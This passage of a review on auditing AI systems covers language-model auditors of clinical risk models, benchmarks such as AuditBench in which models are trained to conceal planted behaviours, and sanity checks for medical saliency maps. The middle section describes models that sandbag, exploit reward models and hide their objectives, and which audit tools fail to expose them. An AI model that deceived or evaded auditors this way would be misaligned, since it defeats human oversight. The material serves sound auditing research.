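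There is a case for using both rule-based checkers and language models. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, planted faults in 140 small scientific data tables. A rule-based checker written from the tables' documentation caught 92 and a language model caught 65, but together they caught 112. The language model caught mixed units and swapped columns that the rules missed. It missed every table with duplicated rows or a shuffled target column.

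### False alarms

Astra reported 1,132 problems in total, far more than anyone had planted. Liu and Yang checked each one on the model itself. A subgroup or a step passed if the shift was at least 0.25 in the reported direction, enough to move a 50% risk to 56%. A reversal passed if the factor's average effect really did have the wrong sign. They had expected about 10% of the reports to fail, but 655 of the 1,089 checkable ones did (60%). After seeing this, they sorted the failures by what the model actually did:

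| Outcome of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the small effects were steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose predictions are built from steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to move a 50% risk to 54%, and one in eight was below 0.05. Liu and Yang set no lower limit for this group, so it includes reports that were accurate but trivial. The false-alarm rate is therefore between 15% and 60%, depending on how small a fault is worth reviewing.

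Audits of clean models listed more problems than audits of flawed ones, with an average of 17.3 against 10.0, and only 3 of the 24 audits of clean models listed none. Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. A certifier who ran the check on only the first problem in each list would therefore have caught 68 of 72 planted flaws and raised an alarm in 6 of 24 audits of clean models. This rule is far easier to use than a list of 17 problems, but nobody fixed it in advance, so it would need a fresh test.

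Some of those six alarms may have been correct. Nobody had planted flaws in the clean models, but models trained on hospital data can have faults of their own. Dong encountered the same problem when a language model flagged 12 of 74 research reports that were supposed to be free of faults. In 8 of the 12, the model had found a real mistake by the experimenter.

Dong also found that the wording of the instructions can greatly change the false-alarm rate. When the instructions presented a program as one step of a larger problem instead of the whole solution, the auditor flagged 36.0% of correct programs, down from 68.7%. It also flagged fewer defective programs, 72.8% compared with 87.7%. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the exact instructions.

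### Few of the surprises held up

Astra also listed relationships in the clean models that a doctor would not expect. If these were real, an audit might produce medical knowledge as well as a list of faults. Liu and Yang tested each one on the patients who joined the trial later, adjusting for all the other inputs. They counted a relationship as holding if it had the predicted direction and its 95% interval excluded zero.

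Of Astra's 601 unexpected relationships, 68 (11%) held, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. A plain regression scan of the training data produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, and 28% of those held. When Liu and Yang first filtered every list by the same test on the training data, Astra's rate rose to 33% and the scan's to 30%, a difference well within chance. Counting each relationship once, 19 of Astra's passed the filter and held, and the scan also found 16 of those.

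The surrogates can be faithful to the model even if most of the surprises are wrong, because much of what a flexible model learns is noise, and an accurate description of the model includes that noise. A relationship can also hold up in later patients and still be unsafe to rely on. The asthma rule would have passed this test easily, even though it depended on patients receiving intensive care. The stroke data have a similar weakness. *The International Stroke Trial database* (Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska, 2011) reports that none of the patients received clot-dissolving drugs, so even a relationship that held in 1996 may not describe patients who get them.

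### Whether weights would have helped

Liu and Yang repeated the audit on the two clean neural networks with the weights loaded in the calculator. The surrogates' mean R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 using queries alone. Two networks and six audits are too few to conclude much from that difference. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find one.

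Their previous study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), compared the two kinds of access more directly. Liu and Yang trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Astra received either the weights in the prompt with no tools, a calculator that held the weights, or a calculator that returned only predictions.

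With the weights in the prompt and no calculator, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 audits of networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable and recovered one of the relationships in only one of three attempts. It had planned a numerical sweep that it could not carry out without a calculator, so it described the network around a single average patient instead. With a calculator it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did as well from predictions alone as with the weights.

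To test auditing for bias, Liu and Yang also trained one network on records that under-reported deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Astra found the group in all three audits with weights and all three without. In six audits of an unbiased version of the network, it raised one false alarm, in an audit with weights. A script found the group in under a second but put the age boundary at 70, while Astra's groups matched the true one almost exactly.

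The weights added nothing, probably because Astra used them to calculate outputs, which it could also get by querying the model. In a small network with a few named inputs, queries can test any part of the model's behaviour.

Weights matter more when someone wants to repair the model. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted flaws in small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reading the weights without tools, named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It then repaired all 16, changing a median of three numbers per network. It also found all five flaws it was given, which were ignored rules and shifted thresholds, with no weights and at most 150 queries. Each took two to three minutes, usually less time than reading the weights.

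A hidden trigger sent requests with missing information straight through when the treatment volume fell inside a window covering about 1% of its range. Each method found this trigger in only one of three networks, and it was a different network for each method.

### Flaws that nobody announced

The flaws in the stroke models were large, and Astra knew what kinds of problem to report. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what Astra would find if the kind of flaw were unexpected, which is when Astra would be more useful than a script. Two other experiments give reason to doubt that it would do as well in that case.

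Nusrat and Nusrat discovered by accident that their first four networks had a fault nobody had planted. It let through about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Claude had instructions to report every departure from the protocol. It reported the planted flaw in all four networks but missed the unplanted one each time.

People have the same trouble. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) gave 200 people explanations and asked them to judge whether an image classifier was fit for use. Some of the classifiers relied on an irrelevant mark in the picture. When participants weren't warned about such marks, none of the explanation methods helped them notice this.

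The way Liu and Yang planted the flaws may also have made them easier to find. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) distinguishes faults that enter through the training data, the model's parameters and the inputs during use. Liu and Yang instead added theirs to the output, which gives each flaw an exact size and a sharp boundary. Flaws that a model learns from data tend to be less distinct. In the simulated study, the records understated the women farmers' risk by 3.0 in log-odds, but the network learned a shift of only 1.6.

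Finally, the stroke models have only 25 inputs. These form 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three, and a program can try all of these in moments. The pedestrian detector in a braking controller takes in hundreds of thousands of pixels, and no single pixel has a medical or physical meaning that an auditor could check against a textbook. The stroke results don't show that queries alone would be enough for such a detector.

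### A procedure a certifier could reuse

Adding flaws to the output lets a certifier test an auditor with only query access to the manufacturer's model. The certifier puts a small program between the auditor and the model, and the program alters the predictions before the auditor sees them. Even a reversal needs only one extra query per patient. The certifier learns how well the auditor works on that model without the manufacturer disclosing anything. The interface must return probabilities, because a plain yes or no would hide most shifts.

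The steps below follow Liu and Yang's method, with changes where other experiments suggest them.

1. Fix the judging rules, the list of flaws and the prompts before the first audit, and lodge them with someone else. Liu and Yang used a private repository, which outsiders have to take on trust.
2. Plant flaws of several sizes, so that the result shows where detection starts to fail. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did this with errors in scientific papers that ranged from subtle to blatant. The best systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones, and the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. Include some flaws of kinds that the prompt doesn't mention.
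3. Use enough clean models. If an auditor raised no alarms on eight of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested 320 clean language models and saw 7 false alarms, which narrows the rate to between about 1% and 4.5%.
4. Protect the blinding. Before their first audit, Liu and Yang discovered that the calculator's error messages revealed the code that added the flaw. They cut the messages down and confirmed that flawed and clean models answered every kind of call in the same form. Afterwards they went through the log of 1,219 calls and found no attempt to look inside the model.
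5. Run comparators on the same models. A purpose-written script shows whether the language model adds anything, a simple surrogate gives its description something to beat, and random candidates show how often a claim passes by luck. Test the script beforehand as well. An early version of Liu and Yang's found no planted subgroups in a trial run, and they had to improve it.
6. Repeat each audit, but count models when calculating the uncertainty.
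7. Check every reported problem on the model by program, with a threshold based on how large an error would change a patient's treatment. Have a person read every alarm on a clean model, in case it is right.
8. Audit the unaltered model in the same way. If the auditor reports nothing serious, the certifier can be fairly confident that the model has no flaws of the kinds and sizes it reliably found in the test. For anything smaller or stranger, the certifier needs other evidence.

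## Language models with planted behaviours: what internal access adds

A script can try every pair of a stroke model's 25 inputs, but nobody can try every text that a language model accepts. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors of such systems need internal access and development records as well as queries. Researchers have since tested part of that argument by planting behaviours in language models and measuring which tools help an auditor find them. In one large comparison, well-designed queries did better than every tool for reading a model's internals.

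### The argument for more than queries

When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known outside audits of leading models relied mainly on queries. They listed several weaknesses of such audits. The auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. If the system includes a filter that blocks bad outputs, the auditor can't test the model on its own. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

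Their paper is a survey with no audit experiment of its own, so the support for each claim comes from other people's work and varies in strength:

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | Support in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, which show how small changes to an input or activation change the output | Search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail | Measured, most clearly for image models. For language models, some query-only attacks were competitive |
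| Further training | See whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed come back | Measured: a small number of harmful examples could undo safety training almost entirely |
| Weights and activations, read with interpretability tools | Learn what the model represents, and perhaps show that some failure can't happen | Mostly argument, plus detailed studies of networks doing simple tasks |
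| Development records | Trace faults to data or shortcuts, and aim tests at gaps in the developer's own | Partly measured: audits of public training data found hateful and child-abuse material. The rest is argument |

Queries can show that a model has a failure but not that it has none, and the case for interpretability tools depends on this limit. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a model adjusts its answers to each user's politics. The auditor could compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but might ask the wrong questions. It would be stronger evidence against the worry if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user was present, because a model can't adapt to something it doesn't represent. This reasoning requires a classifier good enough to detect the information if it were there, and Casper and colleagues accept that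 such methods are still imperfect.

Some of the measured results also give weaker support for internal access than they appear to. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the gradients of an openly available model, then tried them on the closed models. They needed internal access to some model, but not to the one they attacked.

Developers worry that deeper audits would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditor's programs without releasing the weights, or having auditors work in secure rooms at the developer's site, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditing, which uses confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest, offers a legal precedent.

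### The auditing game of 2025

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in those scores and to conceal that it did so. They then asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

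One of the techniques was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features that people can label. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, say that inspecting active features revealed the objective, but note that the sparse autoencoder was only one of several techniques. Three wins out of four therefore show that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but not how much internal access contributed.

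Another game from 2025, in which models deliberately underperformed on tests (sandbagging), is just as hard to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues cite it as a case where query access was not enough. But Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, report that ten detection methods, including some that used internal access, failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

A team of human auditors also can't replay a game once it knows the answer, so nobody can rerun the game with different tools. AuditBench, released in February 2026, avoids this problem by using a language model as the auditor.

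### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Some copies always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through documents that describe it or through example conversations that demonstrate it. They also trained every model to conceal its behaviour when asked about it, using either a weaker or a stronger version of this training. Combining the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two strengths of concealment training gives 56 models.

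The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to give ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Each configuration had 16 runs per target, 896 in total.

With chat alone the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all used queries:

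- **Text completion (58.0%).** The model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format.
- **User sampling (53.2%).** The model writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Prefilling (51.6%).** The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there.

These figures are for versions in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results. When the agent wrote each input itself, the same three techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow any of the three, so a certifier who asks for query access should specify raw text input and control over the start of the answer.

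The five internal tools all worked on activations. One was a sparse autoencoder. Another, the logit lens, translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point towards. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two were steering tools, which add a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model towards honesty or towards confession. Their average effect, compared with chat alone, depended on the kind of model:

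| How the behaviour was planted | Weaker concealment | Stronger concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 3.5 points lower |
| Example conversations | Less than 1 point of difference | 3.8 points lower |

Results differed widely between the tools. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of model, and steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

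Text completion averaged 58.0% overall, but it found 86.6% of the behaviours planted through documents in the weaker version and 82.6% in the stronger. Since the four groups are the same size, it must have averaged about 31% on models trained with conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will readily produce more of them, so much of the tool's lead probably comes from the way the researchers planted the behaviours. On the conversation-trained models with stronger concealment, no tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

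The best tool depends heavily on the behaviour being investigated, as two examples show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the document-trained version with weaker concealment, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 each with text completion and prefilling. The sparse autoencoder helped by showing features related to AI governance, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

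An error in the training data also taught the models with stronger concealment to keep writing after their own answer and make up the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this fault in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled. The figures above come from the experiments they repeated after correcting the data and retraining the affected models.

### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

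Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour, regardless of how the agent used that output. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

The agent often didn't use a useful tool or used it badly. It never called the basic version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

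A tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. In one configuration, the agent could read summaries of conversations between the target and Petri, an automated testing program whose scenarios mostly concern sabotage and similar high-stakes behaviour. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. They were better at spotting a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at spotting one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering towards honesty also misled the agent, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

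Recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than working out the answer. On the model that cheats on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. Someone who knew about the cheating would see the connection at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. The agent also misread query-based evidence. Petri's summaries correctly described a model that grows more and more enthusiastic, but the agent attributed this to flattery.

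Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable auditor might close some of this gap. Until someone shows that one does, a certifier considering an interpretability tool should test it with the people or agents who will use it. The tool's inventors know what they are looking for, so their demonstration is weak evidence of how well an auditor would do with it.

### Internal tools that did help

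An internal tool can seem useful only because the auditor didn't ask the model good questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate a tool's real benefit from the effect of poor questioning. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

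When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanation was missing or false, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how information moves through a network, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues think gradients worked better because they reflect which facts drive the decision, while the other tools mostly show which facts are in the input.

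They also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

Both accuracies are the best anyone could achieve with the information available. I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already knows from the input, the earlier answers and the model's own explanation. If the tool only repeats what those show, both I and the gain are zero. Otherwise, the limit allows a gain of 5 points with I as low as 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the 0.69 nats in a fair coin toss.

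Shenoy and colleagues used internal access to train models further. They planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes each copy describe its planted behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to another model derived from the same original and ask that model what is unusual about its behaviour. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that needed internal access. These percentages shouldn't be compared directly with those above, which come from separate runs in which the older tools scored differently.

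The adapter has clear limits. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had 52 habits that exploited the reward model. With the adapter, the replica disclosed 16 of these habits, up from 2, but never stated the objective behind them. On two sandbagging models where ten earlier methods had failed, 33.0% of the adapter's answers mentioned something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of its answers on comparable models that weren't sandbagging. An auditor could therefore treat such an answer only as a reason to investigate. The adapter also did worse when the behaviour was already in the original model before the adapter was trained. The share of correct descriptions fell from 22% to 8% for one such behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another.

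### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

All these results come from models that researchers altered on purpose, and how they altered them matters a great deal. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small language models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They matched the models so that versions of the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how well the internal tools worked still varied widely with the training method. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The tools also generally worked best when the auditor had an unaltered model for comparison, but many real systems have no such model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026)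 studied planted biases in clinical language models and found that internal tools helped with a racial bias, while steering made an age bias harder to find.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoided the problem by studying behaviours that nobody had planted. Their procedure, published in August 2026, relies on counterfactual experiments, which change one thing in the input and measure whether the behaviour changes. It has four steps:

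1. Run a language model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 answers to each.
2. Have a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the answers and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collect 30 new answers each time, to see which edits change how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

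In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors. This kind of investigation costs about $2 and requires only queries to the model.

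Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test interpretability tools. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. They counted an edit as a true case if it had shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false case if it had shifted it by 15 or less. Claude worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. All three had helped auditors in earlier games with planted behaviours.

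None of the tools helped the predictor. Across 1,294 cases on Gemma, its AUC for telling true cases from false ones was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The result was the same with a second target model and with GPT-5.5 as the predictor. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, with its AUC falling from 0.793 to 0.654. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool and found no improvement.

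The tools changed the predictor's answers for the worse about as often as for the better. Gemma once recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The natural-language autoencoder showed no sign that Gemma represented this limitation, so the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would change nothing. In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a well-known video streamer the user had never mentioned, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor was right without the autoencoder's descriptions but wrong with them, because they were full of famous streamers and misled it.

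Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same tools do better on planted behaviours. A planted behaviour tends to leave a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can search for whatever looks out of place. A natural behaviour usually comes from something in the prompt. The activations then contain the cause, the behaviour and everything else in the conversation, and nothing marks the link between the cause and the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder stated that link in 3 of the 479 cases where the edit did matter.

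The study's design favours queries. It includes only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt, and an auditor could simply run those edits. Developers most want interpretability tools for questions that no edit settles, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictor from altering activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. They regard the result as a bad sign for the harder questions, which seems fair, but the study doesn't test those questions.

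### How far the measurements contradict the argument

The 2026 results conflict with only the part of the 2024 argument about tools that read or shift activations. AuditBench and the counterfactual study found that these tools add little or nothing to good queries on most models. That part of the argument also had the least evidence behind it in 2024. Gradients and further training already had measured results in their favour then, and they account for the clearest gains from internal access since, in Zhong and colleagues' experiment and in the adapter. A regulator who wants auditors to have internal access should therefore make sure that it includes running gradients and training copies of the model, because permission only to look at activations would leave out the methods with the best record.

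None of these experiments let the auditor see the development records, although access to them might have made some of the audits trivial. The AuditBench team used 40,000 documents for each behaviour it planted through documents, and an auditor could have discovered the behaviour by reading a few of them. Records would not always be enough. Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that had learned to comply with encoded harmful requests, from training data that looks either harmless or unreadable. The adapter's answers revealed this behaviour in 57.8% of attempts.

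The measurements strongly support Casper and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. On the same 56 models, the success rate ranged from 22.3% to 58.0% depending on the tool. The measurements don't contradict the point that queries can't prove a model has no fault, and internal tools can't yet prove this either. On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, the agent succeeded in an average of 22.2% of runs across all tools, although every model had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses. An auditor who examines such a model and finds nothing has learned very little about whether it is safe.

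## Heat maps on medical images: explanations that look right and fail tests

A doctor reading a chest X-ray has a few minutes, so any explanation must be quick to read alongside the image. The usual choice is a heat map, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image most influenced the model's output. Heat maps take seconds to read and usually highlight a sensible part of the image, but some methods produce almost the same map for an untrained network.

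### Turning gradients into a picture

A saliency method scores each pixel by its influence on a model's output, and software draws the scores as a heat map. The simplest method uses the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, as a list of pixel brightnesses, and S is the network's score for one diagnosis, such as pneumonia. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which S changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. If brightening it by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, its gradient is 0.2. Computing the gradients normally requires the network's weights, so whoever produces the heat map needs access to them, even though the doctor sees only a picture.

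Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled, and several variants try to improve them:

- **SmoothGrad** adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.
- **Gradient × input** multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. **Integrated gradients** is a close relative that averages the gradients over versions of the image running from blank to complete.
- **Guided backpropagation** sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

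The main variant in medicine is Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across an image, and their last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM combines them in two steps:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the feature map for pattern k and Z is its number of cells, so αₖ is how much strengthening that pattern changes the score, averaged over the cells. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose there are two patterns, with α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.2. A cell where their strengths are 3 and 1 gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3 and appears hot. A cell where their strengths are 0 and 4 gets −0.8, which ReLU changes to zero. Regions that count against the diagnosis therefore look the same as regions that don't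 matter.

### Two tests that use a broken network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. Their simplest example is the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. Everything a network learns in training is in its weights. If a method's map stays the same when the weights change, it contains no information about what the network learned, and an engineer looking for a fault would see the same map whether or not the fault was there.

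The first test randomises the weights:

1. Make a heat map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Work down through the network in the same way until every weight is random. For Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, this took 17 stages.
4. Compare each map with the original, both by eye and by calculation. One measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

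The second test randomises the training data:

1. Shuffle the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe may carry the label "shirt".
2. Train a new network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It can do this only by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing.
3. Compare its maps with those of a properly trained network on the same images.

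Adebayo and colleagues give a medical version of the second test. If someone randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans and the explanation stayed the same, that explanation didn't show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the object stays highlighted |
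| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Positive and negative values scramble, but the object stays visible | Same |

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The methods in the last row show why judging by eye is risky. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, although the signed rank correlation had dropped to zero almost immediately. The outline came from the photograph, because a black pixel has a brightness of 0, so its product with any gradient is also 0. A bright object on a dark background therefore stays visible regardless of what the network has learned.

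The maps that failed also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained why for a network with a single small filter. In that network, a pixel's gradient depends on which of the neighbouring units are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random. A person would often look at an object's edges too, so viewers easily mistake them for the network's reasons.

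*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's results depend on the images. The study used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to name each one. On these pictures, even guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed clearly from those of a network with random weights. A method can fail the test on one task and pass it on another, so a hospital should run the test on its own images and model.

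A pass is also weak evidence that a method's maps are accurate, because a method that returned random noise would pass every time. The test can only rule methods out, but developers still use it as evidence of accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new type of image model and reported that the maps changed greatly once the weights were random.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

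Chest X-ray software from many large vendors marks the location of a suspected abnormality on the image. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) measured how closely heat maps match the places radiologists mark. They trained networks to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, or support devices, and used seven saliency methods to produce the heat maps. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide a reference. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how well one expert's outlines match another's.

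The study measured overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the Jaccard index from the stroke audits, calculated here on the areas inside two outlines. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the hottest pixel, or the single point a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline. The two measures can disagree, as with one heat map of fluid around the lungs that had an overlap of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

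Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its average overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' (95% interval 18.1% to 35.0%) and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). Its overlap was 76.2% lower than theirs on lung lesions, its worst result, but 56.1% higher on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. These figures cover only images in which the model correctly detected the finding, and exclude its misses and false alarms.

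A model can be accurate and still have poor heat maps. For support devices, the AUC was 0.969, but Grad-CAM's overlap was 0.163 and it hit the device only 35.7% of the time. Maps were worse for small, elongated or irregular findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is part of the cause, because its 14 × 14 cells have to cover an image about 2,000 pixels wide. If the image covers 40 cm of the patient, each cell is almost 3 cm across, which is larger than many of the lesions radiologists look for.

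### Why a match with a radiologist doesn't show faithfulness

Either the model or the map can cause a poor match. Saporta and colleagues illustrate this with two models that classify equally well, one using the relevant part of the image and the other something irrelevant, and two saliency methods, one faithful and one not. Three of the four combinations can produce a poor match. In one, a faithful map correctly shows that the model uses irrelevant cues. In another, which they call the "nightmare scenario", an unfaithful map leads a hospital to reject a sound model. The scores look alike, so Saporta and colleagues conclude that nobody should use saliency methods to judge whether a model relies on the right part of an image.

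A good match with radiologists is ambiguous too, because a program that coloured in the heart on every X-ray would match them well on enlarged hearts without using a network at all. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a thought experiment about fractures in which one method highlights the bones and another highlights the markers that show which side of the body is which. A radiologist would find the bones more convincing, but if the network relied on the markers, only the map highlighting them would be faithful.

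A heat map can differ from a radiologist's outline even when the model is sound and the map is faithful to it. *MedicalPatchNet* notes that people tend to outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while saliency methods typically highlight only the edges that best separate large hearts from normal ones. Both are reasonable, but the difference counts as an error in the overlap score.

Faithfulness tests change the image and measure the effect on the model's output. One such test keeps only the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how much of the original output they restore. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports that Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on this test for chest X-rays, lower than the 0.683 for randomly selected pixels. The best method, a version of integrated gradients, scored 0.735. Because Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused and easier to explain, the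 paper advises caution about the measure. Some caution is fair, since a mostly blank X-ray is unlike anything the network saw in training. But the maps' appearance is not a good reason to doubt the test, because the test is meant to check whether that appearance is misleading.

A certifier with only query access can run a simpler version by covering the highlighted region, resubmitting the image and checking whether the score falls. Occlusion, one of the seven methods in the chest X-ray benchmark, builds a whole map this way.

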